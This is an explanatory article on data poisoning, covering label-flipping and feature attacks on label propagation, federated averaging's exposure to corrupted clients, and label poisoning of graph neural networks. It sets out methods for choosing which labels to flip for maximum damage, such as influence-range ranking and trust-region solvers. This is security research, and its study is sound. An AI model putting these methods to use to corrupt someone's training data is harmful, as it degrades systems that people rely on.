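# Data poisoning of graph-based semi-supervised learning and of federated learning

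## Poisoning, learning on graphs and learning across clients

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets to fit a collection of examples. Anyone who can alter the examples can therefore alter the parameters without touching the program. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, give two real-world examples. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with users, picked up offensive statements from them. A group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search. The image-search case is label poisoning, because the false part was the tag.

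A small corruption has unusually wide effects in two kinds of learning. In graph-based semi-supervised learning, a few known labels determine the predictions for many unlabelled points. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model, and a server combines their updates without seeing their data.

### What counts as poisoning

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model to cause a wrong prediction. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the example of stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs. A poisoning attack comes earlier, altering the training data and usually leaving later inputs unchanged. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*,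 consider poisoning harder than evasion because a change to the data affects predictions only through the whole training algorithm. Some attacks combine the two. *Backdoor* attacks, as described in *Witches' Brew* (2020), a study of poisoned image classifiers, require changes both to the training data and to the inputs given to the model after training.

Labels can also be wrong by accident, and sources differ on whether this counts as poisoning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists noisy labels among the non-malicious failures of a learning system, and the NIST taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (Franci, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) counts unintentional alterations as poisoning too. The narrower sense, which covers only deliberate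 changes, is more useful because the same number of wrong labels can do much more damage when an attacker chooses them. A careless annotator's mistakes fall anywhere, whereas an attacker who may change ten labels looks for the ten that do the most harm. The damage from the worst-case attack on ten labels is still an upper limit on what ten accidental errors could do, so engineers have a reason to compute it even if they don't expect an attack.

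### Goal, knowledge and budget

Cinà and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An *untargeted* (or "indiscriminate") attack raises the error rate on clean inputs in general. A *targeted* attack makes the model misclassify particular clean inputs chosen in advance. A *backdoor* is behaviour that the attacker plants during training and that appears only on chosen inputs, often ones that carry a trigger such as a small visual pattern. Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" for the same class of attack. They also describe backdoors that need no added pattern; for example, a model may learn to classify every green car as a bird. Backdoor and untargeted attacks can also overlap, since a backdoor triggered by a feature present in every test example lowers overall accuracy.

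Attackers differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and the training algorithm. This is often unrealistic, but defences should be tested against it because it is the worst case. An attacker who knows less can train a *surrogate model*, a simpler stand-in for the victim's, and compute an attack against it in the hope that the attack also works on the victim's model. Most black-box poisoning works this way, according to Cinà and colleagues. On graphs, Franci and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the inputs and the known labels but does not know which learning algorithm the victim will run. Federated learning favours the attacker because the server sends the current model to every participant, including any that the attacker controls.

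The *budget* is the number or share of labels, or of clients, that the attacker may corrupt. For numerical targets, where a label can shift by any amount, Liu and colleagues limit the total size of the shift instead. Without a limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker who controls every label can determine the outcome.

### A problem on two levels

Together these make an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. The attacker chooses a corruption, the victim trains on the corrupted data, and the attacker's success depends on the model that comes out. Let P be the corruption, B the set of corruptions that the budget allows, T_P the training set after the corruption, and θ the parameters of the model. Then the attacker's task is to

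maximise A(θ_P) over all P in B, where θ_P is the θ that minimises loss(θ; T_P).

A measures the attacker's success, which for an untargeted attack is the model's error on clean test data. The condition after the comma is ordinary training, which the victim carries out in good faith. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which alternates between training until the inner problem reaches a local minimum and using the resulting parameters to improve the poison.

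This takes a lot of computation, because in principle each candidate corruption requires a new training run. Early attacks avoided the problem by targeting models whose inner problem has an exact solution, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) recounts. For neural networks no exact solution is available, so attackers approximate the inner problem or use heuristics that avoid it. The graph method described next does have an exact solution to its inner problem, and it can be written in one line.

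### Learning from a few labels on a graph

People usually have to label data by hand, while unlabelled data are easy to collect. Semi-supervised learning uses both labelled and unlabelled data, inferring the missing labels from similar points whose labels are known. In *transductive* prediction, these inferred labels are all the user wants, as when a company needs a category for each document in a fixed collection. *Inductive* prediction extends to inputs that were unavailable at training time. In the version that Franci and colleagues test, an ordinary supervised classifier trains on the whole collection, using both known and inferred labels, and then classifies new inputs. A false label can affect that classifier both as a wrong training example and through all the inferred labels it has influenced.

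What carries the influence is a graph. Each data point, labelled or not, is a node, and each edge has a weight for the similarity of its two ends. Often the user builds the graph from the points' features, the lists of numbers that describe them. Liu and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel

S_ij = exp(−γ‖x_i − x_j‖²),

where x_i and x_j are the feature vectors of points i and j, ‖x_i − x_j‖ is the distance between them and γ sets how quickly similarity fades. Identical points have weight 1. With γ = 1, points at distance 1 have weight 0.37 and points at distance 2 have weight 0.02. Every pair has an edge, though most of the weights in a large collection may be negligible.

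In other applications the data already includes a graph, such as citations between articles or follows between accounts, and S_ij can be 1 for a link and 0 for none. Altering a point's features also alters its edges when the graph is built from features, but not when the graph is given in advance, so the edges of a given graph have to be protected separately.

### Label propagation

*Label propagation* predicts the unlabelled points by spreading the known labels along the weighted edges. Take two classes, written +1 and −1. The method looks for values ŷ, one per point, that

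minimise ½ Σ_ij S_ij (ŷ_i − ŷ_j)², with the values at the labelled points fixed at their known labels.

The sum is called the energy. A term is large when two similar points receive different values, so low energy means that similar points agree. Let S be the matrix of all the weights, and let D be the diagonal matrix whose entry D_ii is the sum of row i of S, the total similarity of point i to all the points. The energy then equals ŷᵀ(D − S)ŷ. Now split the points into unlabelled ones (u) and labelled ones (l), and set the derivative with respect to the unlabelled values to zero. The result is (D_uu − S_uu) y_u = S_ul y_l, and therefore

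y_u = K y_l, with K = (D_uu − S_uu)⁻¹ S_ul.

Here y_l is the vector of known labels and y_u is the vector of predictions. S_uu holds the similarities among unlabelled points, and S_ul holds those between unlabelled and labelled points. D_uu is the part of D for the unlabelled points, and its entries include their similarities to labelled points. The inverse exists as long as a chain of edges connects every unlabelled point to some labelled one, which a Gaussian kernel guarantees. For classification, the user keeps only the sign of each prediction.

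K is the *influence matrix*. It has a row for each unlabelled point and a column for each labelled one, and K_ij is the weight of known label j in the prediction for point i. Its entries are nonnegative and each row sums to 1, so every prediction is a weighted average of the known labels.

In a chain of four points, for example, point a has the label +1, point b has the label −1, and two unlabelled points, 1 and 2, lie between them. The similarities are 0.8 between a and 1, 0.8 between 1 and 2, and 0.2 between 2 and b, and the rest are zero. The formula gives K the rows (5/6, 1/6) and (2/3, 1/3). Point 1 receives 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 and point 2 receives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so both are classified as positive. Point 2 has no edge to a, but a has twice the weight of b in its prediction because the influence of a passes through point 1. The inverse matrix gives the final values directly, but Franci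 and colleagues describe the same computation as a repeated process. Every unlabelled point takes a weighted average of the values around it, the known labels return to their original values, and the two steps repeat until nothing changes.

K depends on the features and not on the labels, so an attacker who changes only labels can replace the two-level problem with a single-level one. The attacker then flips at most c known labels to make the signs of K y_l wrong at as many points as possible. Liu and colleagues build their attacks on this substitution. An attacker who perturbs features faces a more complicated problem because K changes too.

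### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for mobile phones, which hold typed text and photographs that their owners may not want to upload. Each phone, or *client*, trains a model on its own data, and a central *server* combines the results by a method the paper calls federated averaging. One such exchange, called a *round*, goes as follows.

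1. The server selects some of the available clients.
2. It sends them the current parameters θ_t of the shared model.
3. Each selected client i trains the model for a while on its own data and computes its *update* Δ_i, its new parameters minus θ_t.
4. The clients send their updates to the server.
5. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model.

In the notation of Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, adapted slightly, the last step is

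θ_(t+1) = θ_t + (Σ_i p_i Δ_i) / (Σ_i p_i),

where both sums run over the clients that take part in round t and p_i is the weight of client i. The usual weight is the number of training examples that the client holds. Three clients with 600, 300 and 100 examples would contribute 60%, 30% and 10% of the change.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images. The average of a pair was a bad model if the two networks started from different random parameters, but it fitted the full training set much better than either network did if they started from the same ones. Federated averaging starts every client from the same parameters in each round. In a larger test, on next-word prediction with posts from over 500,000 authors, each treated as a client, federated averaging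 took 35 rounds to reach an accuracy that took 820 rounds when each client computed only one gradient step per round. The paper mentions clients that send corrupted updates but treats them as out of scope.

### Many devices or a few institutions

Federated learning has since spread to very different kinds of client. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give examples in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small enterprises at the Chinese bank WeBank. In their survey, Avent and colleagues distinguish *cross-device* federation, whose clients are phones and similar devices, from *cross-silo* federation, whose clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks that cannot pool their records.

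| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | a million to ten billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | usually all of them |
| Availability | a fraction at any one time | almost always |
| Repeated participation | often only once per training task | most or all rounds |
| Can the server address a particular client? | no | yes |

A single bad client therefore usually has more influence in a cross-silo system than in a cross-device one. With equal weights, one hospital out of five supplies a fifth of every update to the model, while one phone among the thousand selected for a round supplies a thousandth and may never take part again. An attacker who wants a steady presence needs many devices in a cross-device system but only one compromised institution in a cross-silo system, although that institution's identity is known.

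### Two weighted sums

Label propagation and federated averaging come from different branches of machine learning, but their outputs have the same form:

prediction for point i = Σ_j K_ij y_j

change to the shared model = Σ_i w_i Δ_i, where w_i is p_i divided by the sum of the weights.

In each case the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the formula does not depend on whether a contribution is true. Label propagation keeps the known labels fixed, so a false label retains its full weight however strongly the neighbouring labels contradict it. In federated averaging, the server cannot check an update against the data that supposedly produced it, because those data never leave the client. If updates are weighted by number of examples, the server must also rely on the number each client reports.

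Labels have a narrower range than client updates. A label in a two-class problem is +1 or −1, so flipping label j moves the prediction for point i by exactly 2K_ij. An update is a long list of numbers with no natural limit on its size. A client can send an update that did not come from training on any data, which is called *model poisoning* rather than data poisoning.

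## How one wrong label spreads, and which labels matter most

Each known label has a column of weights in the influence matrix K. An attacker who can falsify only a few labels has to find the columns, or combinations of columns, where false labels do the most damage. The entries of K can also be read as probabilities, which makes it easier to see why some columns have much more total weight than others.

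### Influence as a random walk

*Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003), which introduced this form of label propagation, describes a particle that starts at an unlabelled point and moves along the edges of the graph. It steps from point i to point j with probability S_ij / D_ii, so it follows heavy edges more often than light ones, and it stops at the first labelled point it reaches. K_ij is the probability that a walk from point i stops at label j. The prediction for point i is therefore an average of the known labels, with each label j weighted by K_ij. *Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian* (2024) describes the general case in the same way.

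The proof takes three lines. Let P_uu hold the probabilities of steps between unlabelled points, P_ul those of steps from unlabelled to labelled points, and H the probabilities of stopping at each label. A walk either stops on its first step or moves to another unlabelled point and continues from there, so H = P_ul + P_uu H, or

(I − P_uu) H = P_ul.

Multiplying both sides by D_uu turns this into (D_uu − S_uu) H = S_ul, which is the equation for K.

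*Semi-supervised graph labelling reveals increasing partisanship in the United States Congress* (Glonek, Tuke and colleagues, 2019) uses the equation for H to infer the party of each member of Congress from voting records. The weight of the edge between two members is the number of times they voted the same way. Only the party leaders have labels. In the House of 1935–37, three labelled leaders determined the estimates for the other 426 members. Many later Houses had one leader per party and so only two labels. If a clerk had recorded the Republican leader of such a House as a Democrat, every walk would have stopped at a member labelled as a Democrat, and the method would have given every member a probability of 1 of being a Democrat.

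### A worked example

In this example, three unlabelled points form a chain, u1–u2–u3, and a labelled point, a = +1, is connected to u1. These three edges each have weight 1. Two more labelled points, b = +1 and c = −1, are each connected to u3 by an edge of weight 0.1.

Let p1, p2 and p3 be the probabilities that a walk from u1, u2 and u3 stops at a. From u1 the walk goes to a or to u2 with equal probability, and from u2 it goes to u1 or u3 with equal probability. The edges at u3 have a total weight of 1.2, so a walk there returns to u2 with probability 1/1.2 = 5/6. This gives

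p1 = ½ + ½ p2, p2 = ½ p1 + ½ p3, p3 = (5/6) p2,

and the solution is p1 = 7/8, p2 = 3/4 and p3 = 5/8. The walks that do not stop at a divide equally between b and c, which completes K:

| | a | b | c | Prediction | After flipping a | After flipping b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 7/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 7/8 | −7/8 | 3/4 |
| u2 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | −3/4 | 1/2 |
| u3 | 5/8 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 5/8 | −5/8 | 1/4 |

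Flipping the label of a reverses all three predictions, while flipping b reverses none, even though two of the three known labels are then negative. The result for u3 is surprising because u3 has edges to b and c but none to a. Those edges are so weak that five out of six steps from u3 lead back into the chain, and most walks from u3 end at a.

An electrical analogy, which Zhu and colleagues also describe, gives the same numbers with less work. Each edge is a resistor whose conductance is its weight, and each labelled point is held at a voltage equal to its label. Points b and c, at +1 and −1 behind equal resistances of 10, have the same effect on u3 as a single source at 0 behind a resistance of 5. The resistances between a, at +1, and this source are 1, 1, 1 and 5, which add up to 8. The voltage therefore falls by 1/8 per unit of resistance, to 7/8 at u1, 6/8 at u2 and 5/8 at u3.

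A label has a heavy column if walks from many points tend to reach it before any other label. The number of neighbours a labelled point has is a poor guide to its influence. For example, a labelled point whose neighbours are all labelled has no influence on any prediction, because walks stop at the first label they meet and so never reach it.

### The worst small shift of numerical labels

Liu and colleagues treat regression and classification separately. In regression the labels are numbers, such as house prices, and the attacker adds a vector δ of shifts to them. The length of δ, ‖δ‖, can be at most the budget d, where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. The predictions are linear in the labels, so they change by exactly Kδ.

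An attacker who does not know the true values at the unlabelled points can use the clean predictions as estimates and push the poisoned predictions as far from them as possible by maximising ‖Kδ‖. The solution is δ = ±d v₁, where v₁ is the top right singular vector of K, the unit vector that K stretches most. In the worked example v₁ is about (0.98, 0.15, 0.15), so almost the whole shift falls on a. With d = 1, this shift moves the predictions a distance of 1.34, compared with 1.31 if the attacker shifts a alone.

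If the attacker knows the true values y_u, the two signs are no longer equally good, because it pays to push predictions further in the direction in which they are already wrong. The task becomes to

minimise ½ δᵀHδ + gᵀδ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ d, with H = −KᵀK and g = Kᵀ(y_u − ŷ_u),

where ŷ_u stands for the clean predictions. Minimising a quadratic function inside a ball is a *trust-region problem*. This one is non-convex, since the function curves downwards, and a search that always moves downhill may settle at a point on the surface of the ball that is not the lowest. Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the lowest point if it starts with a small enough step directly against g. It then descends inside the ball until it reaches the surface, and continues along the surface. The proof requires g to have some component along the direction in which the function curves down most steeply.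 Where it has none, the paper recommends adding a little random noise. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published the work, objected that the paper calls H indefinite, meaning that it has eigenvalues of both signs, when −KᵀK has no positive ones. The convergence theorem asks only that the smallest eigenvalue be negative, so the result survives the slip.

The most damaging shift generally changes every label, which an attacker may not be able to do. Limiting the number of altered labels turns the problem into sparse principal component analysis, for which solvers already existed. The error rose quickly over the first few altered labels, then levelled off towards that of the unrestricted attack.

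The same method works on some models that can make predictions for points outside the graph. *Manifold regularisation* fits a model to the known labels and penalises different predictions for similar points. If the model is linear, its fitted parameters are again a fixed matrix times the known labels, so the trust-region solver works unchanged. Liu and colleagues tested the attack on California house prices, with 500 labelled and 3,500 unlabelled points. They found it as effective on 4,000 houses the model had never seen as on the unlabelled ones.

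### Which labels to flip

In classification, the attacker must choose at most c labels to flip. Liu and colleagues describe this integer problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always finds the best set. An attacker choosing two of 50 labels can test all 1,225 pairs, using one multiplication by K for each. But 1,000 labels contain about 10^57 sets of 30, too many to test.

Greedy search tries each flip on its own, keeps the one that adds the most errors, and repeats until the budget is used up. It fails when labels cause errors only if they are flipped together. Suppose ten points each depend on three positive labels, d, e and a third, with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Flipping either d or e alone leaves each point's score at +0.2, but flipping both lowers it to −0.6. Suppose also that another label controls three points by itself and yet another controls two. With a budget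 of two flips, greedy search picks those two labels and causes five errors, while flipping d and e would have caused ten.

The alternative in the paper is a probabilistic solver. It gives each label j a probability α_j of being flipped and adjusts all the probabilities at once by gradient descent, so as to raise the expected error. Gradients need smooth functions, and neither a flip nor the sign of a prediction is smooth. The solver therefore replaces the sign by the hyperbolic tangent, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and replaces each flip by a factor between −1 and 1,

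z_j = 2 / (1 + exp[(log(α_j / (1 − α_j)) + G_j) / τ]) − 1,

which multiplies label j. G_j is random noise, the difference of two draws from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. As τ approaches zero, z_j becomes −1 with probability α_j and +1 otherwise, which is a true random flip. A penalty of (λ/2)‖α‖² keeps the probabilities low in place of a hard budget. At the end the attacker flips the c labels with the largest α_j. In the example of d and e, some random samples flip both, and the errors they cause push both probabilities up.

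This method is not guaranteed to find the best set of labels to flip, and a NeurIPS reviewer noted that the classification attack lacked theory. The evidence is an experiment on RCV1, a collection of news stories, with 1,000 labels and budgets of up to 29 flips. Greedy search did worse than the probabilistic solver at the larger budgets.

### Moving points instead of changing labels

Feature poisoning changes K by moving the points from which the user builds the graph, and leaves every label true. In the worked example, suppose the attacker moves a away from the chain, so that its edge to u1 falls from 1 to 0.1, and moves c closer, so that its edge to u3 rises from 0.1 to 1. The predictions for u1, u2 and u3 become −29/71, −39/71 and −49/71. All three change sign, although a and b still carry the label +1. If the attacker moves only a, the predictions are 7/17, 6/17 and 5/17, which are all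 still positive.

Because K is no longer fixed, Liu and colleagues resort to gradient descent on the features of the labelled points. To concentrate the attack on few points, they add a *group lasso* penalty proportional to the sum of the distances the points move, which leaves many points exactly where they were. They tested the attack on images of handwritten digits and plotted the distances in order from the most altered point to the least. They report no error rate, so the damage that feature poisoning can do to label propagation is much less well measured than the damage from flipped labels. If the graph is given in advance, the attacker has to add or remove edges instead, which is a common attack on graph neural networks.

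### The experiments of Liu and colleagues

The regression tests used cadata, with 8,000 California house prices, and E2006, with 19,227 company reports. The classification tests used RCV1, with 20,242 news stories in two classes, and mnist17, the 1s and 7s from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues chose the labelled points at random in each test, and for the main attacks they assumed that the attacker knew the true labels and the kernel parameter γ.

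On the cadata dataset, with prices rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 3 raised the root mean square error from 0.2 to 0.3. The label vector had a length of about 37, so the attack changed it by 8%. The clean model's error was already a fifth of the price range, and the attack increased that error by half, which is serious but well short of a collapse.

Liu and colleagues compared their attacks with three simpler ones. The first added random noise or flipped random labels. The second targeted the points of highest degree, meaning those with the greatest total similarity to all other points. The third targeted the points with the highest PageRank, a score that is high for points that other high-scoring points link to. All three reduced accuracy much less than the optimised attacks did. The random baseline's result confirms that chosen errors are worse than accidental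 ones. The failure of degree and PageRank shows that a label's prominence in the graph differs from its influence in K, which depends on how many walks end at that label rather than at another.

An attacker can do almost as well without the true labels of the unlabelled points. When the attack used the clean model's predictions instead, it chose the same flips on both classification sets, except when limited to a single flip on RCV1, and it did only slightly worse in regression. This is expected when the clean model is right 98% of the time, because its predictions are nearly the same as the true labels. Hiding the true labels therefore does not protect an accurate system. With a less accurate clean model, using predictions might weaken the attack more.

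Not knowing γ hurts the attacker a little more. The victim usually sets γ by validation, and the attacker has to guess it. On cadata, an attacker who used one eighth of the right value still raised the error to 0.218, compared with 0.223 for an attacker who knew γ exactly. Guesses that were too high did worse, because a large γ makes similarity fade so fast that points become isolated in the attacker's version of the graph. The test covered only one regression data set.

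### How many flips bring accuracy down to chance

The best-known result of Liu and colleagues concerns mnist17, and it appears in the paper with three different numbers of flips. Each belongs to its own experiment:

| Data | Known labels | Flips | Share of labels | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist17, abstract | 50 | 2 | 4% | about 50% |
| mnist17, main experiment | not given with the result | 3 | unknown | 50%, up from 1.54% |
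| mnist17, comparison of solvers | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | about 50% |
| RCV1, comparison of solvers | 1,000 | about 30 | 3% | about 50% |

The plots of the main experiment cover several label counts, which a reviewer complained were unexplained, and the sentence about three flips does not specify which count it refers to. The size of the data set is also uncertain. The paper reports 50,000 training points in its abstract but 26,014 images for mnist17 in its list of data sets. Franci and colleagues, who follow the same protocol, count 13,007 training images of 1s and 7s, exactly half of 26,014. These problems don't undermine the claim that a handful of flips is enough, but any mention of the two-flip figure should state that it applies to 50 labels.

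Liu and colleagues conclude that more labels make label propagation more robust. The table supports this in absolute terms, since the number of flips the attacker needed rose from two to five. But the number of labels rose twentyfold, so the attacker needed to flip a smaller share of them.

Why would so few flips suffice? One possible reason lies in a known weakness of label propagation that needs no attacker. Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Poisson Learning*, explain it through the random walk. If labels are very rare, a walk goes on for so long that its starting point no longer matters, and it stops at each label with a probability roughly proportional to that label's degree. Every prediction is then close to the same constant,

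Σ_j d_j y_j / Σ_j d_j,

where both sums run over the labelled points and d_j is the degree of point j. Only points close to a label depart much from the constant. On all ten MNIST digits, accuracy was about 95% with 16 labels per class but around 16% with one. How rare is too rare depends on the graph. For random points joined at a length scale ε, *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020) places the boundary where the labelled share is of the order of ε².

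Suppose that mnist17 with 50 labels is near this state, with 25 labels in each class and roughly equal degrees. The constant is then zero, and small differences between points determine the signs, perhaps very accurately. Flipping two positive labels leaves 23 positive and 27 negative, which moves the constant to −0.08. If the useful differences are smaller than 0.08, every point turns negative, and about half the predictions are wrong because there are about as many 1s as 7s. Accuracy that looks like random guessing would then come from a model that assigns every point to one class. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect on clean data, where the plain threshold put most images in one class when separating 1,100 images of the digit 1 from 1,100 of the digit 2.

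Two observations count against this explanation. With 1,000 labels, five flips would move the constant by only 0.01. And if influence were proportional to degree, flipping the labels of highest degree should have worked well, though that baseline ignores classes, so its flips may have cancelled one another out. Another possible explanation is a narrow kernel. Zhu and colleagues show that as the kernel narrows, label propagation turns into a chain of copies. The unlabelled point closest to a labelled one takes its label, then counts as labelled and passes the label to the next. One label copied early can spread to many points this way, and flipping it flips them all. Liu and colleagues measure only the overall error rate, and a rate of 50% is consistent with both explanations.

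The difference would affect whether users of the method could repair the damage. If the flips mainly shift a constant, correcting for the shift should recover much of the lost accuracy. With one label per class and no attacker, Calder and colleagues raised accuracy from 16% to 85.9% by subtracting the constant before classifying. Liu and colleagues attacked the uncorrected version, which keeps only the sign. If instead one false label has caused the points around it to be misclassified, no overall correction will help those points.

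### Ranking labels by direct influence

K contains the inverse of a matrix with a row for every unlabelled point, which is costly for large collections, and choosing the flips then takes a further search. Franci and colleagues avoid both steps by counting only direct influence. They start from the matrix of single steps, T̄, and take T̄_ij as the direct influence of label j on unlabelled point i, leaving out everything that passes through other points. Label j is a *major influencer* of point i if its share of the direct influence of all labels exceeds one half:

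T̄_ij / Σ_k T̄_ik > 0.5, where k runs over the labelled points.

The *major influence range* of a label is the number of unlabelled points for which it is a major influencer. The attack computes this number for every label and flips the k labels with the highest values.

The threshold is one half because a label with more than half the weight outvotes all the others combined, so flipping it reverses the prediction whatever the other labels are. This would be exact with the full weights in K, but it is an approximation with direct influence. In the worked example, a outweighs b and c at all three points, but its range is only 1 because u1 is the only one it connects to directly. At u3, b and c each have half the direct influence, so neither passes the threshold, and u2 has no labelled neighbour. The ranking still puts a first, although its count is wrong. T̄ adds a second approximation by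 scaling the weights by column before normalising the rows, a scaling that the formula for K does not include.

Adding up the ranges of single labels also ignores combinations. In the greedy search example, labels d and e would each score zero on the ten points that they control only together.

To test the score, Franci and colleagues flipped one label at a time, ran label propagation and compared the resulting error with the label's range. They used MNIST 1s and 7s, RCV1, and the cats and ships of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with labels for 5%, 15% or 25% of the points. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.95 or 0.96 on MNIST, 0.47 to 0.56 on RCV1 and 0.41 to 0.43 on CIFAR-10. Direct influence therefore predicts the error from a flipped label very well for the digits but only moderately well for the other two datasets. The correlations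 were lower, 0.30 to 0.63, when the victim ran *label spreading*, a related method that scales the graph differently and lets the known labels change slightly.

### How the ranking compares with search

Franci and colleagues then compared their attack with both solvers of Liu and colleagues, using the published code. With 5% of the points labelled, the error rates of label propagation were as follows:

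| Data and number of labels | Clean | Labels flipped | Influence range | Greedy | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 650 | 1.25% | 5% | 16.22% | 3.04% | 5.41% |
| | | 20% | 43.98% | 3.04% | 19.46% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 19.12% | 5% | 33.62% | 26.15% | 21.90% |
| | | 20% | 66.29% | 28.90% | 31.90% |
| RCV1, 1,012 | 11.66% | 5% | 22.22% | 19.53% | 19.66% |
| | | 20% | 42.37% | 38.77% | 39.85% |

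The influence range did better in every comparison on label propagation, including those with more labels. The paper reports that the increase in error was 50% larger on average than with earlier attacks, but the advantage varied widely. On RCV1 the influence range beat the better of the two solvers by 0.15 to 9.6 percentage points, while on MNIST greedy search hardly worked and gained nothing from a larger budget.

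These results are hard to reconcile with those of Liu and colleagues, who needed about 30 flips to reach 50% error on RCV1 with 1,000 labels. When Franci and colleagues ran the same code on the same data with 1,012 labels, about 50 flips produced less than 20% error. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues reached 50% with 5 flips among 1,000 labels, whereas greedy search in the later experiments reached 3% with some 32 flips among 650. Liu and colleagues chose the victim's γ by validation and gave the attacker the same value, while Franci and colleagues used a standard software library with its default settings as the victim. An attack computed on one graph is less effective on another, and a few flips do less damage to a graph in which labels have only local influence. The near-perfect correlation between direct influence and error on MNIST suggests that influence there was local. Neither team varied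 the victim's γ, so this explanation remains a conjecture, but the number of flips needed for a given amount of damage evidently depends at least as much on the victim's settings as on the attack.

Ranking by influence range has less of an advantage in inductive learning. Franci and colleagues tested two supervised classifiers, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a small neural network. On RCV1, the probabilistic solver did more damage to the random forest than the ranking did at all twelve combinations of label count and budget. With 5% of the points labelled and 15% of the labels flipped, the error was 48.64% under the solver and 23.09% under the ranking. On CIFAR-10, greedy search did more damage in four of the 24 comparisons.

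Supervised training also removed many of the errors when few labels were flipped. With a quarter of the MNIST points labelled and 5% of those labels flipped, label propagation mislabelled 17.47% of the unlabelled points, but the random forest trained on its output misclassified only 1.62% of new images. With 20% flipped, the forest's error was 33.71%, so this protection weakens as more labels are flipped. Replacing label propagation with label spreading also helped. On CIFAR-10, the error of both classifiers then rose about half as steeply with the share of flipped labels.

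The ranking's speed is its clearest advantage, and here too the paper makes inconsistent claims. The abstract has it "faster by multiple orders of magnitude", and the list of contributions says 2 to 74 times. The measured times are medians of 50 runs, in seconds, for choosing 20 labels:

| | MNIST | RCV1 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence range | 7.67 | 55.45 | 6.44 |
| Probabilistic | 29.65 | 109.51 | 17.52 |
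| Greedy | 86.47 | 711.25 | 479.02 |

The ranking was 2.0 to 3.9 times as fast as the probabilistic solver, the stronger of the two alternatives on RCV1, and 11 to 74 times as fast as greedy search. Only greedy search takes longer as the number of flips grows. If each flip took equally long, the ranking would be more than 100 times as fast as greedy search on CIFAR-10 beyond about 27 flips. Because the score takes a minute or less to compute, an engineer could also run it before training to decide which labels to recheck.

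## Label poisoning of graph neural networks

Label propagation has no parameters to train. A *graph neural network* (GNN) does. It computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, and it learns from the labelled nodes how to weigh those features. In a widely used kind, the *graph convolutional network* (GCN), each layer has the form

H^(k+1) = σ(Â H^(k) W^(k)).

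Each row of H^(0) contains one node's features. Â is a scaled version of the graph's adjacency matrix, with an extra edge from each node to itself, so multiplying by Â mixes each node's row with those of its neighbours. W^(k) contains the trained weights, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. After two layers, a node's representation draws on nodes up to two steps away.

Labels do not appear in this formula and affect predictions only through training, which adjusts the weights until the outputs at the labelled nodes match their labels. All nodes share the same weights, so a false label can damage predictions even at nodes that no path connects to it. This cannot happen in label propagation, because a random walk from those nodes would never reach the false label.

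Training also makes the attacker's work harder, because there is no fixed matrix K and testing each set of flips exactly requires a new training run. In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) found that evaluating one training configuration took about 10 seconds on Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 research papers. With 140 training labels and seven classes, there are 840 possible single flips, and testing them all at that speed would take over two hours. A greedy search for 14 flips would take about 32 hours.

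Lingam and colleagues took a 93-node, three-class subgraph of Cora-ML, split it in ten different ways into 19 training, 19 validation and 55 test nodes, and tested every possible flip of one training label. The worst flip lowered the average accuracy of a GCN from 81.27% to 64.36%, so about nine more of the 55 test nodes were misclassified. This exhaustive search involves no approximation, but its result is weak evidence about the effect of a single flip in a larger graph, where each label is a much smaller share of the training data.

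### Replacing the network with a linear surrogate

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2020) introduced LafAK, the first label-flipping attack on GNNs, in *Adversarial label-flipping attack and defense for graph neural networks*. In a Chinese summary of the work, *图神经网络的对抗标签翻转攻击与防御*, Zhang (张, 2021) explains why the effect of such an attack was hard to predict. GNNs might resist false labels because each node exchanges information only with nearby nodes, or they might suffer badly because deep networks easily memorise wrong labels.

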